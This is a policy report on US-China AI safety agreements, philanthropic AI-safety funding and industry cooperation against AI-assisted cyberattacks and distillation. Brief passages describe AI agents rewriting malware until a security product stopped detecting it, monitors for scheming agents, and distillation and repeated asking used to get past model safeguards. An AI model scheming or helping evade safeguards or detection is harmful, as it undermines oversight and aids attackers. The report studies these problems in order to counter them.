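### Where self-interest may be enough

The alternative is to look for agreements that each side would want even while competing. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in making the race safer even if it doesn't trust China, share frontier models with it or slow down. The obvious candidate is an agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, because both governments are targets.

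A simple calculation shows when this would work. Suppose that misuse costs each country 10 a year if either country's developers release a dangerous model without good protection, and 2 a year if both protect their models. Criminals will use the less protected model, so a country that acts alone gains nothing. If *q* is the chance that the other country protects its models and *c* is the cost of protecting one's own, acting is worthwhile when

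8 × *q* > *c*.

If protection costs 2, each country should act when it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to do so. That takes far less trust than most arms control requires. If protection costs 7, the likelihood must be above 88%. If it costs more than 8, a country gains by cheating even when its partner complies.

So the argument depends heavily on how much of a burden protection places on developers. The burden may be fairly light for a company that runs its model on its own computers and can block suspicious users. It is heavier for the many Chinese developers who attract users by giving away their models' weights, because they might have to hold back their best models. Participants in the discussion at Brookings saw Chinese companies moving towards staged releases for commercial reasons, which could reduce that burden. The argument also leaves out other countries. If a developer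 in a third country released an equally capable model without protection, both powers would have taken on the burden without getting the benefit.

The two governments already cooperate in this way against ordinary crime. According to China's September list, their police jointly broke several drug cases and caught dozens of suspects. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against online fraud had also produced results. Extending that cooperation to AI-assisted fraud could be a natural next step.

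Politics may be a bigger obstacle to a US-China agreement on AI safety than conflicting interests. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) cites a warning from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. The timing of the latest US chip restrictions probably did not ease that concern. Thorbecke wants the two governments to keep safety talks separate from their economic disputes, so that neither can use safety as leverage.

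### What would verification require?

If two countries agreed to stop their developers from releasing models that give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons, they would first need a common test of "substantial help". They could run the test on existing open-weight models and compare scores, as the international network of testing institutes has done for other risks. But some of the test questions would be dangerous to share.

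How they checked compliance would depend on where the model was:

- **Open-weight models** are the easiest to check. Each government can download the other country's models, try to remove their safeguards and run the test.
- **Models offered as a service** are harder. Inspectors can pay for access like any customer, but a company could recognise them and give them a safer version.
- **Stolen models** are harder still. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. To judge whether a company could prevent such a theft, inspectors would have to study its defences, which is exactly what a foreign spy would like to do.
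- **Unreleased models** are the hardest. Satellite images, electricity use and chip purchases can help reveal a large data centre, but they don't show what it is training.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes ways around the last problem, including security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protected channels for employees who report violations. In principle, a device could confirm that a data centre was following the rules without revealing model weights. Much of this technology still has to be built and tested against people trying to defeat it.

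Rules without verification have failed badly before. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after joining it. An agreement limited to released models would be much harder to break in secret, since the evidence would be public. But it wouldn't cover unreleased models, such as those behind the Hugging Face break-in.

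## What does philanthropic money add?

Philanthropic donors mainly fund outside scrutiny of AI companies and research that no company can sell. Donations have grown quickly, but much of the new money comes from shares in AI companies. Some donors would therefore lose money if the scrutiny they fund hurt those companies. Almost nobody has measured whether the grants reduce harm.

### What can donors do that companies and governments can't?

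Suppose a test for dangerous biological knowledge in AI models costs $2 million to build and is worth $500,000 to each of six developers. It is worth $3 million to them together, but none would build it alone. They could split the cost at about $333,000 each, but each would do better by letting the other five pay. A donor who needs no return can pay the $2 million and let everyone use the test for free, as donors have done with software that screens DNA orders.

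Donors can also move before a government has a budget. The group that became METR tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, when Britain had no institute to do so. Single donors can also decide quickly. The research organisation Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, offers about $10 million and aims for final decisions within eight weeks.

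Pooled funds have been slower. Britain's Alignment Project made its first awards seven months after its launch. The companies' AI Safety Fund announced its second group of grantees about a year after asking for proposals, though the grantees had already received their money.

Donors can pay for critics too. A company is unlikely to fund a campaign against itself, and a government that wants AI investment may not want to fund one either. The Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index is critical of AI companies, got much of its money from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

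Money can't buy access to a model, however. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the largest independent funder of AI safety, supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. That grant helped make it possible for a Redwood researcher to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but only because OpenAI gave the researcher access.

### Who pays, and who chooses?

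The table compares six arrangements. The sums cover different periods and purposes, so they show each arrangement's scale rather than its annual spending on AI safety.

| | Donors | Sum | Who selects the work | Main doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Safety Fund** | Four AI companies, three philanthropic organisations and one individual | Over $10 million | The Frontier Model Forum, since 2025 | The developers' own association runs it |
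| **Alignment Project** | Governments, companies, investors and philanthropies | £27 million | UK AISI, with expert reviewers | Developers supply some of the money |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | Its own stake in OpenAI | At least $1 billion in a year, for several causes | Its staff and board | Its wealth depends on OpenAI's success |
| **Humanity AI** | Ten US foundations | $500 million over five years | Each foundation, plus a small staff for a pooled fund | Few ties to developers, but strong views of its own |
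| **ROOST** | Technology companies and philanthropies | $27 million for its first four years | Its own staff | Some donors also use the tools |
| **Coefficient Giving** | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $160 million to one grantee in 2026 | Its own staff | Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic |

### Two pooled funds

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations also contributed. Two of these four philanthropic funders have links to the companies. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, used to run Google, and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

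The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025. The Frontier Model Forum then took over. That December, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 organisations that had received more than $5 million in total. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, meaning they secretly pursue their own aims.

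The Forum chose these projects from over 100 proposals through what it called "a rigorous review process", but did not name the reviewers. It had invited proposals in late 2024, when Meridian still ran the fund, so it is unclear how much of the selection took place after the handover. The next grants will be a better test of whether an industry association chooses differently. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

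The Alignment Project is larger and more open about its methods. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million for research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the total. Microsoft and the Australian government joined at the same time. The original backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and a Canadian research institute.

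The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first funding round. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. Sixty succeeded, about one in 13 of the original applications. The AI Security Institute offers up to £1 million per project, and sometimes more.

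Some of these projects are very different from what a company would normally fund. Economists from Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember and forget. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. If either project works, every developer can use the results, including those that contributed no funding.

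### How much of OpenAI's billion goes to safety?

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion of OpenAI shares and rights to shares, which made it the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025.

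In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its chair, Bret Taylor, named four causes in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*: curing diseases, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which covers most of the foundation's safety work. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, so it seems on course to spend as much as it expected.

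The public figures don't show how much of that is for safety. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* on 1 June that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. He divided the work into biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, but didn't say how much each would get or who the recipients were. At the start of October, the foundation's website still listed that article as its latest news on resilience.

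The best available estimate is therefore that about 13% of the promised billion had a known connection with safety by June, with an unknown part of this for making models themselves safer. The share may have risen since. For comparison, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific data alone, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) detailed another $50 million for 163 local charities.

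The OpenAI Foundation is also spending slowly for its size. American law makes most private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be over $8 billion here, but the rule doesn't apply because the OpenAI Foundation doesn't count as a private foundation. It would have trouble spending that much well in its first year, and it can't easily turn its shares into cash, but $1 billion is still only 0.6% of its assets.

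Anthropic is planning something similar. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. Anthropic will own the fund outright. The company says the shares will not pay for lobbying or political donations, and that much of its safety research will stay in-house. The fund may therefore do more for workers who lose their jobs than for independent testing.

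### Money from outside the companies

Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI in October 2025, partly to counter AI companies' influence. John Palfrey, the president of the MacArthur Foundation, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". Most of the initiative's $500 million will come through the foundations' own grants, which they agree to direct towards shared priorities. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a smaller pooled fund.

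In its first open call, Humanity AI (2026) offered $10 million to American non-profits for work led by the communities that AI affects, including work that challenges AI "that doesn't serve communities". The call covers education, work and culture. Security is one of Humanity AI's wider priorities, but the examples it gives are driverless cars and automated lending decisions. The money therefore adds little to work on catastrophic risks, though it does give critics of the AI companies funding that the companies can't cut off.

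Humanity AI also gives priority to projects that use open-weight or open-source models. This makes grantees less dependent on the big developers, but nobody can take such a model back from a criminal who has downloaded it. Funders who worry most about corporate power and those who worry most about misuse can therefore disagree about whether to support open models.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, concentrates much more on extreme risks. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it offered $40 million in an open call for technical safety research. About a year later it gave four times as much to Resolution alone, more than four times the total funding of the Alignment Project.

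Resolution will use the money to speed up mathematical and experimental research on alignment, partly by having AI do some of the work. The grant guarantees $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. This suggests that good researchers are now harder to find than money. Resolution says it will pay well above what universities and charities usually offer, but it can't match the shares that frontier developers give their staff.

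Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder. A single donor can decide quickly, but the grantee then depends on that donor's judgement and continued interest. Coefficient Giving also funds other causes. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* describes a July 2026 gift to a charity that mostly funds cheap, effective health programmes in poor countries. The gift was more than six times the size of the grant to Resolution.

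### Tools that anyone can use

Grants can pay for software as well as research. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with backing from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and several philanthropies. It builds and maintains free tools that help online services find and remove harmful material. Large platforms have teams for this, but a small forum or a new chatbot company often can't afford one.

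One of ROOST's tools, Osprey, came from Discord, a chat service. Osprey lets a platform write rules for spotting suspicious behaviour and act on them automatically, for example by flagging a new account that sends the same link to hundreds of strangers. In October 2025 OpenAI worked with ROOST on open-weight models that sort messages according to a policy the user writes.

Shared tools improve coverage because companies that would never join the Frontier Model Forum can use them. They are also harder for a donor to influence secretly, since anyone can read and change the code, though donors can still affect which tools ROOST builds first. Attackers can read the code too, so a platform needs to keep its own rules secret even if the software that runs them is public.

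### Does company money buy influence?

A donor can steer research in its favour without censoring anyone, by funding honest scientists to study something else. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies funded a great deal of medical research through a council with respected scientific advisers, and much of that research concerned causes of disease other than smoking. The individual studies could be sound even though the programme as a whole distracted from the question of whether smoking caused disease.

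The best evidence on industry funding comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies funded by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report results in the product's favour and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 in every 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. Flaws that standard checks detect did not explain the difference, so a reviewer who relies only on those checks could miss the bias.

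There appears to be no similar comparison for AI safety, and the medical evidence applies better to some AI grants than to others. A company that pays someone to evaluate its own model is in much the same position as a drug manufacturer. A company that helps pay for a mathematician's work on alignment has less to gain from a particular answer, but the choice of topics is still a concern. Both pooled funds support technical research that developers can use, and neither exists to check whether developers keep their promises or whether they should slow down.

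Individual grants don't suggest that company money has kept researchers from criticizing the companies. For example, the AI Safety Fund gave FAR.AI a grant to measure how far attackers are ahead of the safeguards on language models, and the results could embarrass every company that contributed to the fund. However, a few grants chosen by unnamed reviewers can't rule out bias in which proposals the fund rejected.

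The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest conflict of interest. If one of its grantees found a flaw that took 1% off OpenAI's value, the foundation's shares would lose about $1.4 billion, more than ten times what it had announced for resilience in June. Its leaders may be willing to accept that loss, but they also have close ties to the company. Zaremba spent more than a decade there, and after the 2025 restructuring nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

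Some of its grants could also create customers. With the Rockefeller Foundation, it announced $50 million to help cities use frontier AI in public services. The money may well improve those services, but it could also lead cities to buy from OpenAI, one of the few companies that sell frontier AI.

The field is so small that the same people and organisations often have several roles in it. Apollo Research received money from a fund that OpenAI helped to pay for, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists it among four organisations that now assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists seven advisers to the Alignment Project. One works at Google DeepMind, and another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero,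 which won one of the project's 60 grants. These ties are a good reason to publish who judged which application, though they don't show that anyone acted improperly, and a panel without them might not know enough to choose well.

Donors without a stake in OpenAI aren't neutral either. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a seat on its board. It has also supported a programme that places technology fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Critics see the programme as a way for one billionaire to shape AI policy. Officials close to President Trump attack Anthropic's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and has also influenced Coefficient Giving. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can accuse the evaluator of bias because of its donors, whoever they are.

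Relying on AI wealth to fund independent scrutiny of AI is also risky, even if no one behaves badly. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects this wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan points out that independent scrutiny would then rise and fall with the value of the companies it examines. If AI shares crashed, testers could lose their funding while every model already released remained in use.

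### How the funders reply

The funders say they want independent work because they can't solve these problems alone. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at the company, said the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Some funders have put independence into their terms. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026), OpenAI promised the money in November 2026 for research on AI and children, and the research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative findings. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects that may challenge the company's own proposals. The charities in the foundation's community programme may use any company's AI, or none.

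These terms address the crudest kinds of influence, such as a funder blocking a researcher from publishing. But a contract can't help a proposal that the funder never chose, or stop a grantee from softening a conclusion in the hope of another grant.

Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which became safe partly because independent bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories tested electrical products. It is a good example, but it matters who paid. Fire insurers financed the laboratory at its start in 1894, and they wanted its tests to find every fault because they lost money whenever faulty wiring burned a building down. A foundation that owns a quarter of an AI developer has more mixed motives.

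The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution in the United States, is a closer model for funders who can't avoid industry money. Since 1980 the government and the makers of motor vehicles have each paid about half of its core budget, and an independent board and scientific committees choose the research. After industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, the institute had outside scientists reanalyse the data. In 2000 they confirmed the link, which supported stricter rules for the industry funding the institute.

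Of the four arrangements that take developers' money, the Alignment Project is the closest to this design. A government body runs it, it has many donors, and no developer is known to provide more than about a fifth of the total. The AI Safety Fund has moved away from this design since losing its outside manager. It could reverse that fairly cheaply by appointing a panel from outside the industry and publishing the members' names.

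### What has the money achieved?

Funders mostly report how much they spent and whom they funded. This shows that they kept a promise to give money, but not whether anyone is safer. The Alignment Project made its first awards only in February 2026, so it is too early to expect much from them. The AI Safety Fund has had more time, having made its first grants in 2024. When the Forum announced the second round, it said it hoped the projects would have an impact, but gave no example of a developer that changed a model or delayed a release because of the fund's research.

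The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is probably the best example of philanthropic money producing a result. With Redwood's help, METR corrected OpenAI's first public account of what its agents were trying to do. Even in this case, nobody has shown that the correction prevented another attack.

Funders could learn more about what their money adds by following the applicants they turned down. In a 2011 study of American medical research, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared the publications of scientists who narrowly won a grant from the National Institutes of Health with those of scientists who narrowly missed one. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over five years, partly because many of those who missed out found money elsewhere.

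The Alignment Project could do something similar with the 41 shortlisted proposals it didn't fund. In a few years it could check how many went ahead anyway, and whether developers use their results less often than those of the 60 winners. The comparison would be rough, because the groups are small and the reviewers presumably picked the better proposals. Publications would be a poor measure of success, so it would be better to ask developers which methods they have adopted, and to have an outside tester check whether those methods make a model harder to misuse.

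## Does cooperation limit AI-assisted cyberattacks?

Cooperation slows AI-assisted attackers and has helped defenders find thousands of software flaws, but no public data show that it has reduced the damage from attacks. An attacker who loses one account can often open another, steal one or switch to an open-weight model. Defenders also repair flaws much more slowly than AI finds them.

### From a closed account to a stopped attack

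A developer may first notice an attacker through its own detection tools, a tip from a partner or public sources, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. The company then closes the accounts and uses what it learned to improve detection. It may also warn the victims, the authorities and other developers.

The attacker may then give up, move to another company's model, or adapt, for example by using a false name. Only giving up ends the harm for good, although moving and adapting take time. A warning to other developers helps mainly by making it harder for the attacker to move.

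### What happened to the attackers?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, spied on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The material it stole included the software for a drone's vision system. AI agents did much of the work, and when a security product detected the group's malware, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

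Anthropic says in every case it stopped the activity on its own service and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Microsoft had published a report on part of the Russian campaign in July, which gave other defenders something to look for. Anthropic doesn't say what the group did next. A state intelligence service can use other models or hire more programmers, so the spying probably continued.

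Another case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. In one breach they took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider. Anthropic banned their accounts and contacted governments, industry partners and victims. But the attackers were already stealing victims' keys to AI services, which let them run further attacks without their own accounts, in one case for about three weeks. A lone activist who attacked European political parties used only stolen keys for a month.

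Attackers also keep what they produced before their accounts were closed. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One automated search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic banned the group and set up extra monitoring, but the group could still use or sell what it had found.

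Closing one Russian group's accounts did not end its use of AI. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had worked together to close the accounts of five state-linked groups, including Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group also known as APT28. In November 2025 Google reported that APT28 had attacked Ukraine with malicious software that requested instructions from an AI model as it ran, a type of attack that Meserole told Congress was new that autumn. The model was an open-weight one from the Chinese company Alibaba, though this doesn't prove that the account closures drove the group to an open-weight model.

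The most specific example of one developer warning others concerns fraud. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to play the imaginary partners, who sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. They used other companies' models to suggest replies and create pictures. No single developer could see the whole scheme. Anthropic sent the relevant findings to the other developers and evidence about the apps to Apple and Google.

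Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. That is encouraging, but it also means weaker models were enough for all these attackers.

### Closed accounts don't measure harm

Anthropic has analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Such figures measure activity, not harm prevented. If a company bans twice as many accounts next year, it may have become better at detection, there may be more attackers, or the same attackers may be opening more accounts.

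To measure harm, developers would have to publish how long each attacker was active before detection, how many victims they had reached and whether they reappeared elsewhere. Researchers would also need data from victims, such as incident reports, insurance claims and ransom payments, and would need to know whether AI played a part in each attack. They could then compare attackers who lost access at one company with similar attackers who lost it at several companies at once. If the second group did less damage afterwards, that would be good evidence that sharing warnings reduces harm.

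### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can also give defenders a powerful model before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. They included companies whose software much of the internet depends on. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month. About 150 more organisations from sectors such as power, water and healthcare, in over 15 countries, joined later (Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*).

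Anthropic uses its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The table compares the company's figures for reports and repairs on 22 May, as reproduced in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), with its latest count (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
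|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, and maintainers fixed about 23. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. It also sent more than 3,000 reports without an independent check, so some will turn out to be mistaken. But outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so false alarms probably explain only part of the backlog.

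Anthropic agrees that repair is now the bottleneck. In May it said that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to move its support steadily from finding flaws towards fixing them. Organisations that repair their own code are much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

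Critics doubt Anthropic's figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws, because it follows the software industry's custom of keeping most flaws secret for up to 90 days so that users can update first. But this doesn't explain why its dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws when its detailed ledger listed only 202, as Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check these counts against the ledger.

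OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and has since made it part of a wider programme called Daybreak. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company verifies their identity, monitors their use and requires them to attest that their work is authorised. Individuals have also had to use a hardware security key since September.

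There are two levels of access. Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, removes the outer filters that block many security questions. Daybreak Red provides models trained for tasks such as proving that a flaw is exploitable. In OpenAI's own test, its ordinary model completed 1.5% of risky requests, the same model with Blue access completed 2%, and the Red model completed 95%. Most of the danger from wrongly approving an applicant therefore comes from Red access.

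OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June, users of OpenAI's code-checking tool had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the company's software had classified over 500,000 as fixed. These counts don't show how serious the flaws were, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI also pays security researchers to help open-source maintainers check reports and write repairs. That project led to dozens of repairs in its first five days, and it addresses the bottleneck more directly than another search for flaws would.

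Early access has to reach many defenders to be useful, but every new participant gives attackers another possible way in. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Excluding everyone else also reduces the developer's sales. In August, OpenAI delayed its model Astra after tests showed critical hacking ability, while offering vetted defenders a different model with fewer restrictions (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)).

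### Who hears first about a weakness in cryptography?

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a weakness tells the people who can assess or repair it before telling the public. Anthropic did this in November 2026 with research on lattice cryptography, a leading way to protect data against future quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical quantum attack on this type of cryptography.

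Anthropic showed the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, on 16 November. It published them two weeks later, and CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The assessment concludes that the attack is nowhere near breaking ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two US standards it might affect. It would need vastly more computation to break them than earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible.

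The attack matters because the computation it needs grows relatively slowly as the cryptography gets stronger. If an older attack takes 2ⁿ steps, where *n* is the size of the problem, doubling *n* from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies the steps by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with over 300 digits. If a new attack takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps, the same doubling multiplies them by only about two million. The new attack can still be slower at the sizes people use today if each step takes long enough. These formulas are simplified, but they show why an impractical attack can still worry cryptographers.

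The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, though it is unclear whether the improvements will bring it closer to breaking the standards. It advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems far more easily. It also recommends using the highest security level an application can support and combining methods that rely on different mathematics. NIST, which sets the US standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Ryan (2026) likewise explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography.

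The two weeks' notice let experts prevent a needless panic. But this was an easy case, because nobody had to repair anything before publication. Nobody had to in July either, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no production system used.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the National Security Agency had advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

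This disclosure has therefore already changed what some defenders do. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, but outsiders can't check that while the details are secret. The companies also point out that labs outside the United States are doing this research too. One of those labs could find the same weaknesses and tell nobody.

### Copying a model without its safeguards

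Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains a weaker "student" to answer the same way. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that secretly do it with a rival's model, usually through fake accounts. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards, and if its developer releases the weights, any attacker can use it.

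In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made public statements about such copying within two weeks of each other. OpenAI's was a letter to a congressional committee on competition with China. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one set of nearly 5,000 fake accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second set. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a warning about one network of resellers could help expose several companies.

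Zhipu's behaviour shows why it matters that every leading developer takes part in cooperation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic could see part of the attack on its rival because Zhipu was using Claude to grade the rival model's answers. The rival might never have seen that evidence unless Anthropic passed it on.

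The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement lets its members share such warnings, but Meserole told Congress that clearer legal guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. This suggests companies were still unsure how much they could tell each other.

Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, and stopping distillation protects its revenue as well as the public. It gives detailed figures for how much its rivals copied, but these don't show how much worse the rivals' models would have been otherwise. Even if distillation stopped completely, Chinese developers would still have their own researchers and data.

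### How much time does a restriction buy?

In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean the gap has grown.

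Open-weight models also have weak safeguards against cyber misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that SaferAI set it. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers could get it to comply by asking again a few times.

A restriction that only the leading companies keep therefore buys roughly six months. How much that is worth depends on how fast defenders repair their systems. Suppose defenders know about a set of flaws at the start and repair half of those remaining every *h* months. After a lead of *L* months, the share still open to attack is

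2^(−*L*/*h*).

| Time to repair half the flaws | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 22% |
| 12 months | 79% | 69% |

Fast defenders fix nearly all their flaws in either case. Slow defenders still have most of theirs, and an extra two and a half months barely helps them.

Flaws in open-source software seem to be repaired relatively slowly. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all the repairs it knew of by 2 November were for those flaws, more than 60% of them would still have been open over five months later. Users then have to install each repair, which can take much longer.

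The lead that Mythos Preview gave defenders may already have run out. Glasswing began on 7 April, so an open-weight model with the same abilities would have been due in October or early November if the usual gap had held. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

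Repairs can also help attackers, because anyone can study the change an open-source project publishes to learn what was wrong. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox repairs into working attacks for six releases before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Projects therefore need to deliver repairs sooner after publishing them, as well as write them faster.

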